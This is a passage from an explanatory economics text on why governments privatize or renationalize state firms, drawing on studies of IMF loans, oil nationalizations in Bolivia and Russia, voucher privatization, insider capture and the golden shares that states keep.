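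When they then analyzed the figures year by year, controlling for year and world region, the link with deficits disappeared. This test removes worldwide trends but not lasting differences between countries in the same region, which is the opposite weakness to that of Bortolotti and colleagues' test. In both studies, however, fiscal strain in one year does little to predict how much money a government raises from sales in the next.

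The International Monetary Fund (IMF) attaches conditions to its loans to governments that are running out of foreign currency. Angin and Naqvi (2024), in *Winner Takes All?*, call privatization a defining feature of these programmes since the 1980s. Brune and colleagues found that for every dollar a country owed the IMF in the early 1980s, it sold about 50 cents more in assets over the following fifteen years. In the yearly figures, the link appeared only in the 1990s, at about 4 cents a year. Debts to the World Bank, which enforced its conditions less strictly, had no clear effect.

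Countries that owed the IMF more raised much more money from privatization but completed only slightly more sales. Brune and colleagues therefore think that the loans mainly increased the prices investors would pay, because buyers trusted a government that had accepted outside supervision. The evidence for this is indirect, since the number of sales doesn't reflect the size of the firms sold. The IMF may instead have pushed countries to sell larger firms.

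Ghana and Nigeria illustrate the argument. Ghana owed the IMF an average of 9.3 per cent of its output in the 1990s and sold assets worth 21.6 per cent of its 1985 output. Nigeria owed the IMF nothing and sold only 4.2 per cent, and its sales stalled around the time it stopped taking part in IMF programmes in 1994. Nigeria had the larger deficit, at 5.1 per cent of output compared with 1.5 per cent in Ghana, so a weak budget was not enough to produce large sales. But most of Ghana's proceeds came from a single gold company, Ashanti Goldfields, so the difference may be due as much to what each country had to sell as to the IMF.

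Countries that borrow from the IMF differ from others in many ways, and some governments may have signed an agreement because they already planned to sell state firms. Brune and colleagues applied a statistical correction for selection and the link remained, but such corrections cannot fully account for a government's intentions. The study may also understate the effect of fiscal strain. Strain is one reason countries go to the IMF, so comparing countries with equal IMF debts leaves out any effect that deficits have through the loans.

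Political institutions influence how quickly a government under fiscal strain can act. Bortolotti and Pinotti (2003), in *The Political Economy of Privatization*, studied 21 industrialized countries from 1977 to 1999 and found that those with majoritarian systems, where one party can usually govern alone, were more likely to privatize and sold more. Where several parties share power, each can veto privatization and has a reason to hold out in the hope that another party's supporters will bear the cost. Fiscal strain then has to continue until one of them gives way.

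### Testing foreign competition

Evidence on foreign competition is thinner. Brune and colleagues added each country's trade and inflow of foreign investment, both as a share of output, to one version of their test, and neither had a detectable effect on privatization. But these are crude measures of competition. Many of the largest firms that governments sold in the 1990s were telephone and electricity companies, which faced little competition from imports even in open economies. It mattered more for these companies whether the law allowed foreign rivals to enter the market.

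Alitalia, Italy's state-controlled airline, lost many passengers to foreign low-cost airlines such as Ryanair soon after the EU finished opening its internal air travel market in 1997. Also in 1997, the European Commission approved a large injection of state money into Alitalia on condition that it would be the last. The government tried to sell the airline to Air France-KLM in 2008, but the buyer withdrew after unions opposed its terms. Ministers then lent Alitalia €300 million, a loan the Commission ruled illegal that November. A group of Italian investors took over the main business in January 2009.

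The sale did not make the airline competitive, and it became insolvent again in 2017. After more state loans, the government set up ITA Airways, which replaced Alitalia in 2021. The Commission allowed the state to invest €1.35 billion in ITA because it judged that a private investor might have done the same. Lufthansa bought 41 per cent of ITA in January 2025. Foreign competition and the limits on aid twice pushed the Italian government to find a private owner, but did not stop the state from becoming an owner again in between.

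Governments may also privatize because others have done so. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a collection on the spread of liberal policies, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett distinguish coercion, competition, learning and emulation. Applied to privatization, coercion would include an IMF condition requiring sales, and competition would include a government's fear of losing investors to a neighbour that has already sold. Learning would mean copying sales that worked elsewhere, and emulation would mean copying an admired country without checking the results.

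These explanations are hard to separate, because each implies that sales in one country will follow sales in another. Brune and colleagues point out that governments began selling firms in the late 1980s and early 1990s, before there was much systematic evidence that firms did better after a sale. Careful learning from the results of earlier sales therefore seems a weak explanation for the early sales, although ministers may have relied on a few well-known British examples.

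### Why high prices lead to nationalization

Governments tend to take over oil and mining firms when profits are high, which suggests that a need for money does not always lead them to sell. In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) found that governments around the world were more likely to nationalize oil industries between 1960 and 2006 when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. In a VoxEU article, they report that the result for institutions also holds within countries, so a government is more likely to seize oil firms when there are fewer checks on its power.

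*Privatization and Nationalization Cycles* (Chang, Hevia and Loayza, 2009) describes similar findings for other minerals. An earlier study of the eight largest exporters among developing countries, from 1960 to 2002, found that high prices predicted seizures better than political or economic crises did. This suggests that governments seize firms mainly because high prices give them more to gain. None of these studies shows that a larger deficit by itself makes a seizure more likely.

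Bolivia has nationalized its oil industry and reopened it to private companies more than once. It took over Standard Oil's business in 1937, invited foreign companies back in the 1950s, and nationalized Gulf Oil's business in 1969. In the 1990s, when gas prices were low, the government sold controlling interests in six large state companies, including the national oil company. Foreign investment rose steeply, and the country's known gas reserves more than tripled between 1999 and 2000.

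Gas prices then climbed, but the government collected most of its share through fixed royalties. Suppose a field produces gas worth $100 million a year and the state receives $40 million. If the price doubles and the payment stays at $40 million, the state's share falls from 40 to 20 per cent, and the company keeps the whole gain. Something like this happened in Bolivia while average incomes fell and inequality rose. About 60 people died in protests over gas exports in October 2003. Evo Morales won the presidency in December 2005 after promising nationalization, and took over the gas fields the following May.

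Bolivia's private gas companies could not easily leave, because they had already paid for wells and pipelines they could not use elsewhere. Sunk capability thus made them easier to seize, whereas it kept the American laboratories under state control. A tax that took a larger share of profits when prices rose might have given Bolivia's government less reason to seize the companies.

Chang and colleagues explain cycles of nationalization and privatization with a model in which a government weighs output against equality. Private owners pay productive workers more, so people work harder but incomes are less equal. A state owner cannot resist evening out pay afterwards, and workers make less effort because they expect this. In every version they calculated, state ownership was better for the average worker when the commodity price was above a certain level, and private ownership was better below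 it. When the price is high, the country can give up some output in return for sharing income more evenly.

The economists designed the model to reproduce patterns they had already described, so its fit to those patterns is not independent evidence for it. It also assumes that the government cares about all workers equally, which many governments that seized oil companies did not. Its most useful result is that if taking a firm back becomes more costly, governments nationalize less often but also privatize less often, because they know a sale will be harder to reverse. Strong legal protection for investors could therefore keep an existing state firm in state hands longer, although it would also raise the price buyers offer.

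High profits can also persuade a government to keep a firm it already owns. In the release condition from the first section, a commodity boom raises the income the state would give up by selling. Buyers don't raise their offers by as much, because they know that governments seize firms during booms, so the state does better by keeping the firm. Fiscal strain makes the income harder to give up, as with the profits of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which reduced the US deficit while the profit sweep lasted.

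### Foreign rivals and new state shareholdings

Foreign competition has recently led governments to take ownership stakes in some industries, mainly where they fear depending on a rival country for something their armed forces or other industries need. China refines most of the world's rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets, and it restricted exports of several of them in April 2025. That July the US Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of preferred shares in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare earth mine, and became its largest shareholder. The department also guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years. In August the US government agreed to take about 10 per cent of Intel for $8.9 billion.

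In April 2025 the Chinese owner of British Steel was preparing to close Britain's last two working blast furnaces. Parliament met on a Saturday and passed a law that let ministers direct the company without buying any shares, and officials arranged the raw materials needed to keep the furnaces running.

Cheap foreign steel or magnets would normally be a reason for a government to stop paying for domestic production, but it pays anyway if it believes that foreign supplies might stop in a crisis. Whether a government sells or rescues a firm therefore depends on how easily the country could do without that firm. Italians could fly with other airlines when Alitalia failed, but the United States had no other large mine to turn to for rare earths.

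The American and British governments both had large deficits in 2025, so fiscal strain did not prevent these interventions, though it may have influenced the form of the Intel deal. The whole $8.9 billion came from grants and other awards already promised to Intel, so the government received shares for money it would otherwise have given away.

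## Visible inefficiency and changes of government

Poor performance is the most common argument for selling a state firm, yet governments often keep firms they know are inefficient. British governments subsidized loss-making coal mines for decades, although officials could easily compare the cost of coal from different pits. Inefficiency is more likely to end state control when outsiders can see it and a new government gains little from keeping the firm.

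### Jobs, votes and covered losses

The Hungarian economist János Kornai blamed much of the waste in socialist economies on the soft budget constraint, under which the state covers firms' losses. Suppose a state railway loses €10 million a year on a little-used line, and its managers would risk a strike over closing it only if closure saved the railway at least €2 million a year. If the railway bore the whole loss, they would close the line. If the treasury refunds 90 per cent of any loss, closure saves the railway only €1 million a year, so they keep the line open.

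Kornai's argument explains why managers tolerate losses, but ministers also need a reason to keep paying for them. Shleifer and Vishny, in *Politicians and Firms*, argue that ministers do so to win political support. State firms hire more people than they need, often at above-market wages, and their employees tend to support whoever protects their jobs. Suppose 1,000 surplus jobs cost €40 million a year. A minister might value the votes at €15 million and count the taxpayers' annoyance as a loss of only €5 million, since each taxpayer pays very little, so the minister gains from the jobs even though the country loses.

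One example is a set of Italian state steel plants near Naples that paid workers but never produced anything. Another is American city services, which typically employed 20 to 30 per cent more people than private contractors to produce the same output.

On this theory, selling a firm may change little, because the minister can pay a private owner to keep the surplus staff. Shleifer and Vishny suggest that such payments are harder to make when the firm is profitable, since subsidies to rich shareholders would cause a scandal. A profitable firm therefore cuts surplus jobs after a sale, while a loss-making one keeps them in return for subsidies. A heavily regulated private firm may even have more surplus staff than a state firm, because the minister can make its shareholders pay for them.

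Politics can influence hiring in private companies too. *The Cost of Political Connections*, by Marianne Bertrand and colleagues in the Review of Finance, reports that chief executives of French companies who had a political background kept weak plants open and opened new ones before local elections, though their companies got no favours in return.

### Performance before and after a sale

*The Financial and Operating Performance of Newly Privatized Firms* (Megginson, Nash and van Randenborgh, 1994) is the best-known comparison of firms before and after privatization. It covers 61 companies from 18 countries and 32 industries that governments sold, wholly or partly, through public share offerings between 1961 and 1990. Sales, investment and efficiency increased after privatization, and profits rose from about 5.5 to 8 per cent of sales. To the researchers' surprise, the companies did not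 cut jobs overall.

Later studies using the same method had mostly similar results. In *The Financial and Operating Performance of Privatized Firms during the 1990s*, D'Souza and Megginson (1999) found higher profits, output and efficiency at 85 companies from 28 industrialized countries. Narjess Boubakri and Jean-Claude Cosset found the same kinds of improvements at 79 companies in developing countries.

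A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of the sale from those of other changes at the time. A government that sells its telephone company may let in competitors in the same year, and share offerings tend to come when the stock market is doing well. Comparing each firm with private firms in its industry reduces this problem. Rafael La Porta and Florencio López-de-Silanes did this for 218 Mexican firms and found that they quickly caught up with their private rivals after privatization. But employment fell by about half. Roughly a third of the extra profit came at the expense of laid-off workers, and most of the rest came from higher productivity.

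Studies that compare state and private firms at a single point in time have less consistent results. The India Forum (2021) notes that the results vary by sample, period and country, and that many of the studies compare firms in different sectors. A state firm may also have duties that its rivals lack, as Japan Post does with its rural counters. According to *Is Privatization Necessary?*, the performance of state and private firms overlaps a good deal, though the private average is somewhat higher.

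Reviewers have become more cautious about privatization since the 1990s. In a 2018 survey of developing countries, Saul Estrin and Adeline Pelletier concluded that private ownership does not automatically bring gains. The results depend on regulation and on how the government carries out the sale.

### Selling the best firms first

Governments do not choose at random which firms to sell. *The Decision to Privatize* (Dinc and Gupta, 2011) found that India tended to sell profitable firms and those with lower wage bills first. If a government sells its best firms, they will outperform the rest under any owner. Comparing the same firm before and after its sale controls for a constant advantage, but not for an improvement that began before the sale.

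Dinc and Gupta used political competition in India to estimate how privatization affects firms' performance. The government delayed sales in regions where the governing party faced stronger competition, and a close election has no obvious connection with how well a factory is run. They could therefore isolate the differences in privatization that came from politics, and they still found that privatization improved performance. Their method would fail if close elections affected firms in other ways, for instance if ministers pressed firms in contested regions to hire more people.

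Together, the studies are fairly good evidence that privatization improves profitable firms. They are weaker evidence about loss-making firms, which governments tend to sell late or never, and which privatization would change least if Shleifer and Vishny are right.

Governments could instead give state managers more freedom. The India Forum argues that Indian state firms have already gained some autonomy, and that the theoretical case for selling them is hard to make until such reforms have been fully tried. Shleifer and Vishny are less hopeful. They point to French-speaking Africa, where governments gave some managers incentive contracts but often cancelled the contracts once the managers began laying people off.

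### Why a majority may reject a sale it would later support

*Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) showed how a majority can vote against a reform that would benefit a majority. Its example is trade reform, but the argument also fits a privatization programme. The table applies the paper's proportions to 100 voters, 40 in private firms and 60 in state firms, with gains and losses in euros a year.

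| Voters | Number | Expected result before the vote | Actual result after a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private workers | 40 | Gain of €200 | Gain of €200 |
| State workers who find better jobs | 20 | Loss of €67 | Gain of €200 |
| Other state workers | 40 | Loss of €67 | Loss of €200 |

Each state worker knows that 20 of the 60 will gain, but not which 20. Each has a one-in-three chance of gaining €200 and a two-in-three chance of losing €200, an expected loss of about €67. So all 60 vote against the programme, and it fails by 60 to 40. The result holds even if voters are rational and indifferent to risk.

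Suppose a government carries out the programme anyway. After a year, the 20 state workers who found better jobs know they have gained. If an opposition party proposes to renationalize the firms, these workers side with the 40 private workers, and the programme survives by 60 votes to 40.

The winners gain €12,000 in total and the losers lose €8,000, so the winners could promise to compensate the losers in full and still gain €4,000. But once the firms are private, the same majority of 60 could vote to stop the payments. State workers who foresee this have little reason to trust the promise.

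Uncertainty can also help a reform pass even if it would hurt most voters. In another of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples, 30 per cent of voters would gain and 70 per cent would lose a little, but before the vote everyone expects to gain. The reform passes, and the next vote reverses it once the losers discover who they are. But a rejected reform stays rejected because nobody learns who would have gained. Fernandez and Rodrik think this helps explain why authoritarian governments in South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey had to impose trade reforms on businesses that later defended them.

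Ciccone (2001), in *Resistance to Reform*, replied that uncertainty need not work against useful reforms. If all 100 voters had the same 60 per cent chance of gaining €200, each would expect to gain €40 and all would vote in favour. The programme in the table fails because 40 voters are sure to gain, which leaves poor odds for the other 60. Many state firms are in a similar position, because their staff bear most of the risk of a sale. But in most countries state workers are far outnumbered by other voters, so they would usually need allies or a close election to block a sale.

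Ciccone also found that a reform can gain supporters once it begins, because people move into the work it favours. Some of them would have voted against it at the start.

### What a new government changes

Budget pressure may force a sitting government to push through the unpopular first step. In Japan, Koizumi did so by calling an election over privatizing the post office in 2005. A newly elected government may find it easier because it often owes little to the staff of state firms. Shleifer and Vishny mention the conservative governments of Britain and France, which could not expect those workers' votes and sold the firms. Greek conservatives, however, could replace almost all the staff of state firms with their own supporters, and showed little interest in selling.

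If this is right, a strong civil service makes privatization more likely, because ministers who cannot easily use a firm for patronage give up less by selling it. Three countries picked to illustrate a theory are weak evidence for it, but Indian data also suggest that parties matter. Between 1991 and 2010, coalitions further to the right sold more shares in state firms, while coalitions with sharper ideological divisions sold fewer.

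Electoral competition can bring reformers to power and then make them cautious. The harm from a sale falls mainly on the place where the firm operates, while the benefits are spread across the country. In a close race, a few thousand angry employees could decide a seat, which probably explains the delays that Dinc and Gupta found in contested regions. They also found that the government never privatized a firm in the home state of the minister in charge.

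An approaching election might instead speed up a sale. Ivanovic, Uberti and Imami (2023), in *Opportunistic privatization*, argue that politicians can use subsidies to persuade a firm's new private managers to run it in ways that win votes. This requires money for subsidies and a buyer willing to accept political conditions.

Polls before India's 2004 election predicted victory for the governing Bharatiya Janata Party, which planned to give up control of many state firms. It lost to the Congress party, which needed the support of communists who opposed the sales. To measure how investors expected the change of government to affect privatization, Dastidar, Fisman and Khanna (2007), in *Testing Limits to Policy Reversal*, compared the shares of partly privatized companies with those of private companies over four days.

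Shares in companies that the BJP had definitely decided to privatize fell by 3.5 per cent relative to those of private companies. Shares in companies it was only studying for privatization fell by 7.5 per cent, although investors had presumably been less confident that these would be sold. Dastidar and colleagues infer that investors thought the new government would find it harder to reverse a definite decision. Among the companies due for privatization, shares in those that had not laid off workers fell about as much as shares in those still under study. Layoffs may have reassured investors because the old government had already taken the blame for them.

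Share prices reflect investors' expectations, which may have been too hopeful in this case. The Congress-led government sold hardly any controlling stakes in its ten years in office. The BJP returned to power in 2014 and sold Air India in 2022, but such sales have been rare. Banerjee, Sane and colleagues (2022) found in *History of disinvestment in India* that governments of both parties had largely preferred to sell minority stakes. The India Forum (2026) reports that the government's disinvestment receipts in the year to March 2026 came from only six transactions, worth about 169 billion rupees.

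### Selling shares cheaply to bind successors

A government that expects its opponents to reverse a sale can try to give voters a stake in it. *Machiavellian Privatization* (Biais and Perotti, 2002) models a contest between two parties in which middle-income voters initially favour redistribution. Suppose the left-wing party offers such a voter €100 in benefits, but its policies would reduce the value of shares in privatized firms by 40 per cent (again, the figures are invented). A voter with €200 of shares would lose €80 and still support the left, but one with €300 would lose €120 and support the right.

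The government therefore wants middle-income voters to hold more shares than they would buy at a fair price. It can sell the shares at a low price and ration them so that rich investors do not buy most of them. Biais and Perotti's *Machiavellian Underpricing*, an earlier version of the model, implies that a more unequal country needs a bigger discount, because its middle-income voters are poorer and less willing to buy.

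Selling shares cheaply to voters protects a privatization from being reversed only while those voters keep the shares. Someone who sells at a profit in the first week no longer has a financial stake in keeping the firm private. When Britain sold half of British Telecom in 1984, it offered small investors bonus shares if they kept their shares for three years.

Dastidar and colleagues note that the French Socialists left earlier privatizations in place when they returned to power in 1988, as did Britain's Labour Party in 1997. Labour did impose a one-off tax of about £5 billion on the privatized utilities, arguing that the previous government had sold them too cheaply. Small shareholders may have discouraged Labour from renationalizing the companies, but buying them back would also have been expensive, and the party had already dropped its commitment to public ownership.

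### When people can see the waste

Inefficiency is easiest to see when a comparable private firm does the same work. A city can compare the cost of its own refuse collection with a contractor's bid, but a national electricity grid has no domestic rival, and secrecy prevents such comparisons for a warhead factory.

Published accounts help outsiders judge a firm that has no close rival. *The Privatization Dividend*, a World Bank note on the study of 61 companies, explains that the economists could make their comparison because the firms had issued prospectuses and annual reports. Accounts are most useful when they separate the cost of public duties from other losses. Otherwise managers can blame any loss on an unprofitable rural service, and critics can call the cost of that service waste.

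Users who complain can turn a state firm's poor performance into a political problem, but the economist Albert Hirschman observed that competition may quieten them. Nigeria's state railway performed badly in the 1960s, and the customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries instead of protesting. The government kept covering the railway's losses, so losing those customers did not force its managers to improve. A private rival does more to end state control if the government does not replace the revenue lost when customers leave.

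State firms can survive even when hardly anyone needs what they make. In a paper for Carnegie India, officials who worked on closing Indian state enterprises ask why these are easy to create and hard to wind up, even when they no longer serve any public purpose. The officials mostly blame a lack of political will. A firm whose products few people need has few customers to complain about it, while its employees still have every reason to defend their jobs.

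## Mass privatization after communism and capture by insiders

After communism fell, Czechoslovakia and Russia each tried to privatize more than a thousand firms within a few years, partly by giving shares to citizens almost free, whereas India has sold its state firms a few at a time for more than thirty years. Both post-communist governments gave up ownership quickly, but in many firms the managers, or financiers close to politicians, gained control and took much of the value for themselves. The Russian state later took back some of the largest firms.

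### Why reformers hurried

Reformers expected to have little time. Former communists and state managers were still powerful, and an election might have returned them to office. Managers were also moving property out of firms that nobody properly supervised. A quick sale would take the firms away from politicians and give millions of new shareholders a reason to defend the market.

In *Privatizing Russia*, Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993) made the political case for fast privatization. The three economists had contributed ideas to the Russian programme, so they were defending their own work. They argued that cheap shares pleased people, unlike price rises and spending cuts, which hurt them, but that a slow programme would hand out too little to win much support. They also thought that privatization in eastern Europe met so much resistance that any deliberate delay would stop it.

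### Vouchers in Czechoslovakia

Any adult Czechoslovak could buy a booklet of 1,000 investment points for about $35, roughly a week's wages. About 8.5 million people took part in the first wave, in 1992, which offered shares in nearly 1,500 firms over five rounds of bidding. They could bid for shares themselves or give their points to an investment fund.

Before each round, officials set a price in points for each firm's shares. Suppose a brewery offered 10,000 shares at 50 points each. If people ordered 6,000, they got them, and officials offered the other 4,000 in the next round at a lower price. If people ordered 20,000, nobody got any, and officials raised the price for the next round.

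Investment funds collected about 70 per cent of the points. Many of the largest funds belonged to banks in which the state was still a major shareholder. A bank could therefore lend to a firm that its fund partly owned, and it had little reason to push that firm into bankruptcy.

### How Russian insiders got most of the shares

Russia's programme began by turning large state firms into companies with shares, all of which the state held at first. Each firm's managers and workers then chose one of three sets of benefits:

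- Workers received 25 per cent of the shares free, but without votes, and senior managers could buy 5 per cent cheaply.
- Managers and workers together bought 51 per cent, with votes, at a price based on the firm's book value in July 1992. High inflation soon made this very cheap.
- Managers could buy up to 40 per cent cheaply if they promised to keep the firm out of bankruptcy.

By July 1993 about 78 per cent of the firms had chosen the 51 per cent option, mostly out of fear that outsiders would otherwise take control. Almost none chose the option that favoured managers most.

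The public could bid for some of the remaining shares. Each Russian could collect a voucher for 25 roubles, about 5 US cents, and use it, sell it or give it to a fund. A firm typically auctioned about a fifth of its shares and divided them among the vouchers it received. The average firm offered about 11,000 shares and received 5,300 vouchers, so each voucher bought about two shares. Managers also bid, and bought more shares from their workers. Two small surveys, covering 55 firms together, found that insiders ended up with an average of 61 to 70 per cent of the shares.

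The auction prices valued all of Russian industry at between $5 billion and $10 billion, or about $100 per employee, compared with $100,000 in American manufacturing. Boycko and colleagues argued that old equipment could not explain such a gap, and concluded that bidders expected workers, managers and the government to take about 99 per cent of the value that should have gone to shareholders.

Investment funds did little to restrain the managers. Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski, in *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms*, surveyed 148 Russian funds with shares in about 5,000 firms and found that the funds had relatively little influence because insiders dominated the firms.

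### Loans for shares

In 1995, the Russian government still held large stakes in oil and metal companies. It was short of money, and President Boris Yeltsin faced an election the following June that a communist might win. A group of bankers offered to lend the government money, with shares in about a dozen companies as security. If the government did not repay them by September 1996, they could sell the shares. It did not, and the lenders mostly sold the shares to companies they controlled.

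In December 1995 the Russian government auctioned the right to lend it money against a 45 per cent stake in Yukos, an oil company. Menatep, a bank headed by Mikhail Khodorkovsky, helped run the auction, and a company linked to Menatep won it with an offer of $159 million, only $9 million above the minimum. The organisers turned away a rival group that said it would pay more, saying it had not put down its whole deposit in cash. The winning price valued Yukos at $353 million. By mid-1997 the stock market valued it at about $6 billion, although part of the rise came from Yeltsin's re-election.

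The bankers had a strong reason to help Yeltsin win because they would not own the shares until after the election. Governments that sell shares cheaply to constrain their successors also give buyers a stake in the result of an election, but they usually spread the shares among many voters.

### How insiders take value out

An insider who controls a firm but owns only part of it can gain by moving its money to a company he owns outright. If a manager owns 30 per cent of a firm, a dollar of profit left there is worth 30 cents to him, but a dollar moved to his own company is worth a full dollar. He would gain even if 40 cents of each dollar went on fees and bribes. QinetiQ's managers, by contrast, made their fortunes from a rise in the firm's value, which also benefited the other shareholders.

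In March 1997, soon after the company managing the CS group of investment funds changed hands, about 1.2 billion crowns of the funds' money was spent on overpriced shares in a poultry business, a practice Czechs called tunnelling. The small investors who owned the funds had no say in the purchase.

Yukos controlled several oil producers that also had outside shareholders. It bought their oil cheaply and resold it through trading companies, so the profit appeared where the outside shareholders had no claim to it. This also cost the tax authorities money. Kraakman, Black and Tarassova (2000), in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance*, estimate that in 1996 Yukos itself reported about $4 a barrel less revenue than it should have.

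### Why early winners stop the reform

In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, people who gain from a reform defend it afterwards. *Winners Take All* (Hellman 1998) accepts this but argues that the early winners may also block the next reform. Suppose a manager can buy oil at home at a controlled price of $5 a barrel and sell it abroad for $15 (again, invented figures). He welcomed the law that freed exports, but he will oppose one that frees domestic prices, because it would end his $10 margin.

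Hellman calls the result a partial reform equilibrium. The winners are few, rich and well organised, while the losses are spread across everyone else. The winners want neither a return to state ownership nor courts and competitors that would limit their profits. Partial reform becomes stable because they can block further change.

To test this, Hellman grouped countries by how far they had freed prices, trade and private business, and excluded countries affected by war. The Gini coefficient in the table is a standard measure of inequality.

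| Extent of reform | Output in 1994 as a share of 1989 | Rise in Gini coefficient, 1987–88 to 1993–94 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 83% | 18% |
| High intermediate | 65% | 43% |
| Low intermediate | 57% | 53% |
| Slow | 72% | 30% |

Countries that stopped reforming halfway had the deepest slumps and the largest rises in inequality. Countries with more political freedom tended to reform further, so Hellman recommends giving more power to the people who lose from reform, whereas earlier theories advised shielding reformers from them. He acknowledges that his figures cannot prove causation. Many of the advanced reformers hoped to join the European Union, and that hope probably encouraged both democracy and reform. The Czech Republic also doesn't fit the pattern well, since it counted as an advanced reformer but suffered from tunnelling, in which insiders siphoned assets out of firms.

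His evidence also weakens the argument for speed. Voters in six of the more reformed countries threw out reforming governments, but liberalisation scores fell only twice between 1989 and 1994, both times slightly. Russia may have been different, because its communists were stronger and parliament fought President Yeltsin over the reforms until he dissolved it in 1993.

### What happened to the firms

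Brown, Earle and Telegdy (*The Productivity Effects of Privatization*, 2005) followed manufacturing firms in four countries that began under state ownership. They measured multifactor productivity, the output a firm gets from its labour, capital and other inputs combined. Governments often sold better firms first, so the researchers preferred a method that allowed each firm its own starting level of productivity and its own growth trend.

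"The Productivity Effects of Privatization" estimates that majority privatization raised productivity by about 15 per cent in Romania, 8 per cent in Hungary and 2 per cent in Ukraine, but lowered it by 3 per cent in Russia. Foreign owners raised it by 18 to 35 per cent in all four countries. Under domestic owners, gains appeared within a year everywhere except Russia, where they took five years. The estimates change noticeably with the method used to adjust for which firms were privatized, so the small Russian and Ukrainian figures are best read as close to zero.

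*Effects of privatization and ownership in transition economies*, a wider review by Estrin, Hanousek and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion. Firms improved quickly under foreign owners, while results under domestic owners were weaker and varied with each region's policies and institutions. In the former Soviet republics, domestic private ownership had either no clear effect or a negative one. *When Does Privatization Work?* compared state and privatized firms in Central Europe and found significant gains under outside owners but not under insiders. The gains came from higher revenue, with no comparable fall in costs.

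Czech privatization avoided Russia's giveaway to insiders, but its results were still disappointing. Hanousek, Kočenda and Svejnar (2004), in *Ownership, Control and Corporate Performance After Large-Scale Privatization*, found that few types of private owner improved Czech firms' performance. Keeping shares away from a firm's own staff was evidently not enough, because fund managers could take the money instead.

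Russia's tycoons managed their firms better than their reputation suggests. Guriev and Rachinsky (2005), in *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism*, traced large firms to their ultimate owners and found that the tycoons ran theirs more efficiently than other Russian owners did. *“Loans for Shares” Revisited* argues that the loans-for-shares auctions did less economic harm than most accounts claim. Yukos raised its oil output by about 80 per cent between 1999 and 2003, and by then it was publishing fuller accounts and paying dividends. But the way Khodorkovsky had acquired the company still mattered politically.

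### Whether Russia could have done better

Boycko and colleagues defend the concessions to insiders as necessary for any privatization to happen. Managers and workers already controlled the firms in practice, and their lobbies controlled parliament. Offering workers a large share split them from the managers who opposed the sales. The economists argue that managers would have blocked the programme if the government had imposed large outside shareholders. They also warned in 1993 that privatization would not be enough without competition, tighter credit and protection for shareholders.

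Kraakman and colleagues had supported rapid privatization but changed their minds. They argue that it leads to massive self-dealing unless a country already has courts and regulators able to prevent such abuse. Russia made matters worse by selling its largest companies cheaply to people who then used their wealth to corrupt officials and block new rules. Heavy taxes, crime and bureaucracy also left honest owners with little reason to invest. Kraakman and colleagues accept that managers would have stolen from state-owned firms too, but argue that theft after a sale discredits privatization itself.

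The defence is fairly convincing for the voucher sales, which had to pass a hostile parliament. It does not cover loans for shares, which came two years after the paper. The state already held those stakes and could have kept them until it could run an open auction, though Yeltsin might then have had to fight the election without the bankers' help.

### Russia takes firms back

Russian police arrested Khodorkovsky in October 2003, and the tax authorities demanded about $28 billion from Yukos. In December 2004 the government auctioned Yukos's main oil producer for about $9.4 billion to an unknown company, which the state oil company Rosneft bought within days.

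The state seized Yukos partly because insiders had captured it, but also because Khodorkovsky was financing opposition parties and oil prices were rising. Rising prices make governments more likely to take over oil firms. Other tycoons who had gained from loans for shares stayed out of opposition politics and kept their companies. In 2005 the state gas company Gazprom paid about $13 billion for control of one of these companies, Sibneft. But the rigged auction of 1995 and years of tax avoidance made Yukos an easy target, since few Russians thought its owners deserved the company.

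Since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian prosecutors have gone to court to seize many more firms. In 2024 a court gave the state the Chelyabinsk Electrometallurgical Plant, a large maker of metal alloys, after prosecutors argued that regional officials had no right to privatize it in the 1990s. Other cases rested on corruption or foreign ties, so flawed privatization explains only some of the seizures. A Moscow law firm estimated that the assets taken by the middle of 2025 were worth about 3.9 trillion roubles, or $50 billion.

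The government has resold some of these firms to other private owners. Rolf, a large car dealership chain, had a new owner within a year of its confiscation. These resales need not reduce state control, because an owner who could lose the firm in court has good reason to do what officials want.

### Poland's slower exit

Poland had more than 8,000 state firms in 1990. It sold some to foreign companies, floated others on the stock market, and leased many smaller ones to their employees. Its mass privatization did not begin until 1995 and covered only 512 firms, which it put under 15 investment funds. In each firm, one fund held a third of the shares, which gave it both the votes and a reason to watch the managers.

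Delaying privatization did less harm in Poland than Russian reformers feared it would do in Russia. The Polish government had cut subsidies and opened the market to imports, and many firms began to reorganize while the state still owned them. Workers' councils also monitored managers. The same delay might have done more harm in Russia, where cheap state credit still kept failing firms alive. Woodruff (2003), in *Property Rights in Context*, links the later difference between the two countries' company law to how each had privatized.

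Poland also reversed some of its privatizations. In 2017 a state-controlled insurer and a state fund bought about a third of Bank Pekao, one of the country's largest banks, from the Italian bank UniCredit for 10.6 billion zlotys, about $2.6 billion at the time. UniCredit had bought its shares openly and could have gone to court if the state had tried to seize them. A Polish government that wants more firms back has to pay for each one, whereas Yukos's owners had depended on a deal with one president, and his successor could take their company without compensating them.

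## Control that governments keep after a sale

A government can sell most or all of a firm's shares and still choose directors or veto a takeover. This is called residual control, and examples include QinetiQ's special share and the state's remaining third of Japan Post. Keeping control at the sale avoids the expense of buying it back later. The Polish state, for example, had to pay UniCredit to regain control of Bank Pekao.

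### How often governments keep control

Bortolotti and Faccio (2008), in *Government Control of Privatized Firms*, examined 141 firms in developed countries that governments had wholly or partly sold on the stock market before 1997. They traced each firm's shareholders through any intermediate companies to the final owner, and measured that owner's share of the votes by the smallest stake along the way. If a state owned 50 per cent of one company, which owned 30 per cent of another, they counted the state as controlling 30 per cent of the votes in the second.

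They also searched the sale prospectuses of 104 of the firms for golden shares, a term they use broadly for any special power of the state and any rule in the company's articles that limits other shareholders.

At the end of 2000, the state was still the largest final owner of 42 of the 141 firms. Its direct holdings in these firms averaged 37 per cent of the votes, and holdings through other companies raised the average to 52 per cent. Another 46 firms had a different main owner or none, but their prospectuses gave the state a golden share. Governments thus kept some form of control over 88 firms, or 62.4 per cent.

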